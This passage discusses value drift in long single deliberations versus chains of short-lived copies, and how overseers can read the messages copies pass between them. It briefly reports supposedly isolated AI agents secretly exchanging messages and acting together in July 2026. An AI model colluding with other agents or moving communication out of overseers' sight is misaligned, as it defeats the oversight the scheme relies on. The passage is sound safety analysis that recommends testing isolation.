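A single long deliberation needs no messages between copies and can use everything the person knows. But as Carlsmith's galaxy Joe illustrates, the person's values may change during it. Wei Dai also points out that a misunderstanding that leads a group of copies to do harm could lead one person to do the same harm, given enough time. In a forum discussion about the Relay experiment, one participant suspected that most people would accidentally destroy themselves if they had enormous power. He didn't think he would have been safe to scale up five years earlier, even judged by his own values.

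Values can drift both across a series of short runs and during one long deliberation, but drift across short runs may be easier to catch. Every copy starts with the original person's values, so a change can reach later copies only through what a copy writes down, where an overseer might notice it. A long deliberator's values can change without leaving any record. However, a long deliberator can remember what they used to value and ask why they changed their mind, which a copy that knows only its own question can't do.

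The advantage of short runs also depends on the copies communicating only through messages that someone can read. METR (2026) reported that supposedly isolated AI agents exchanged messages and acted together in July 2026. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to test whether copies are isolated before relying on their isolation.
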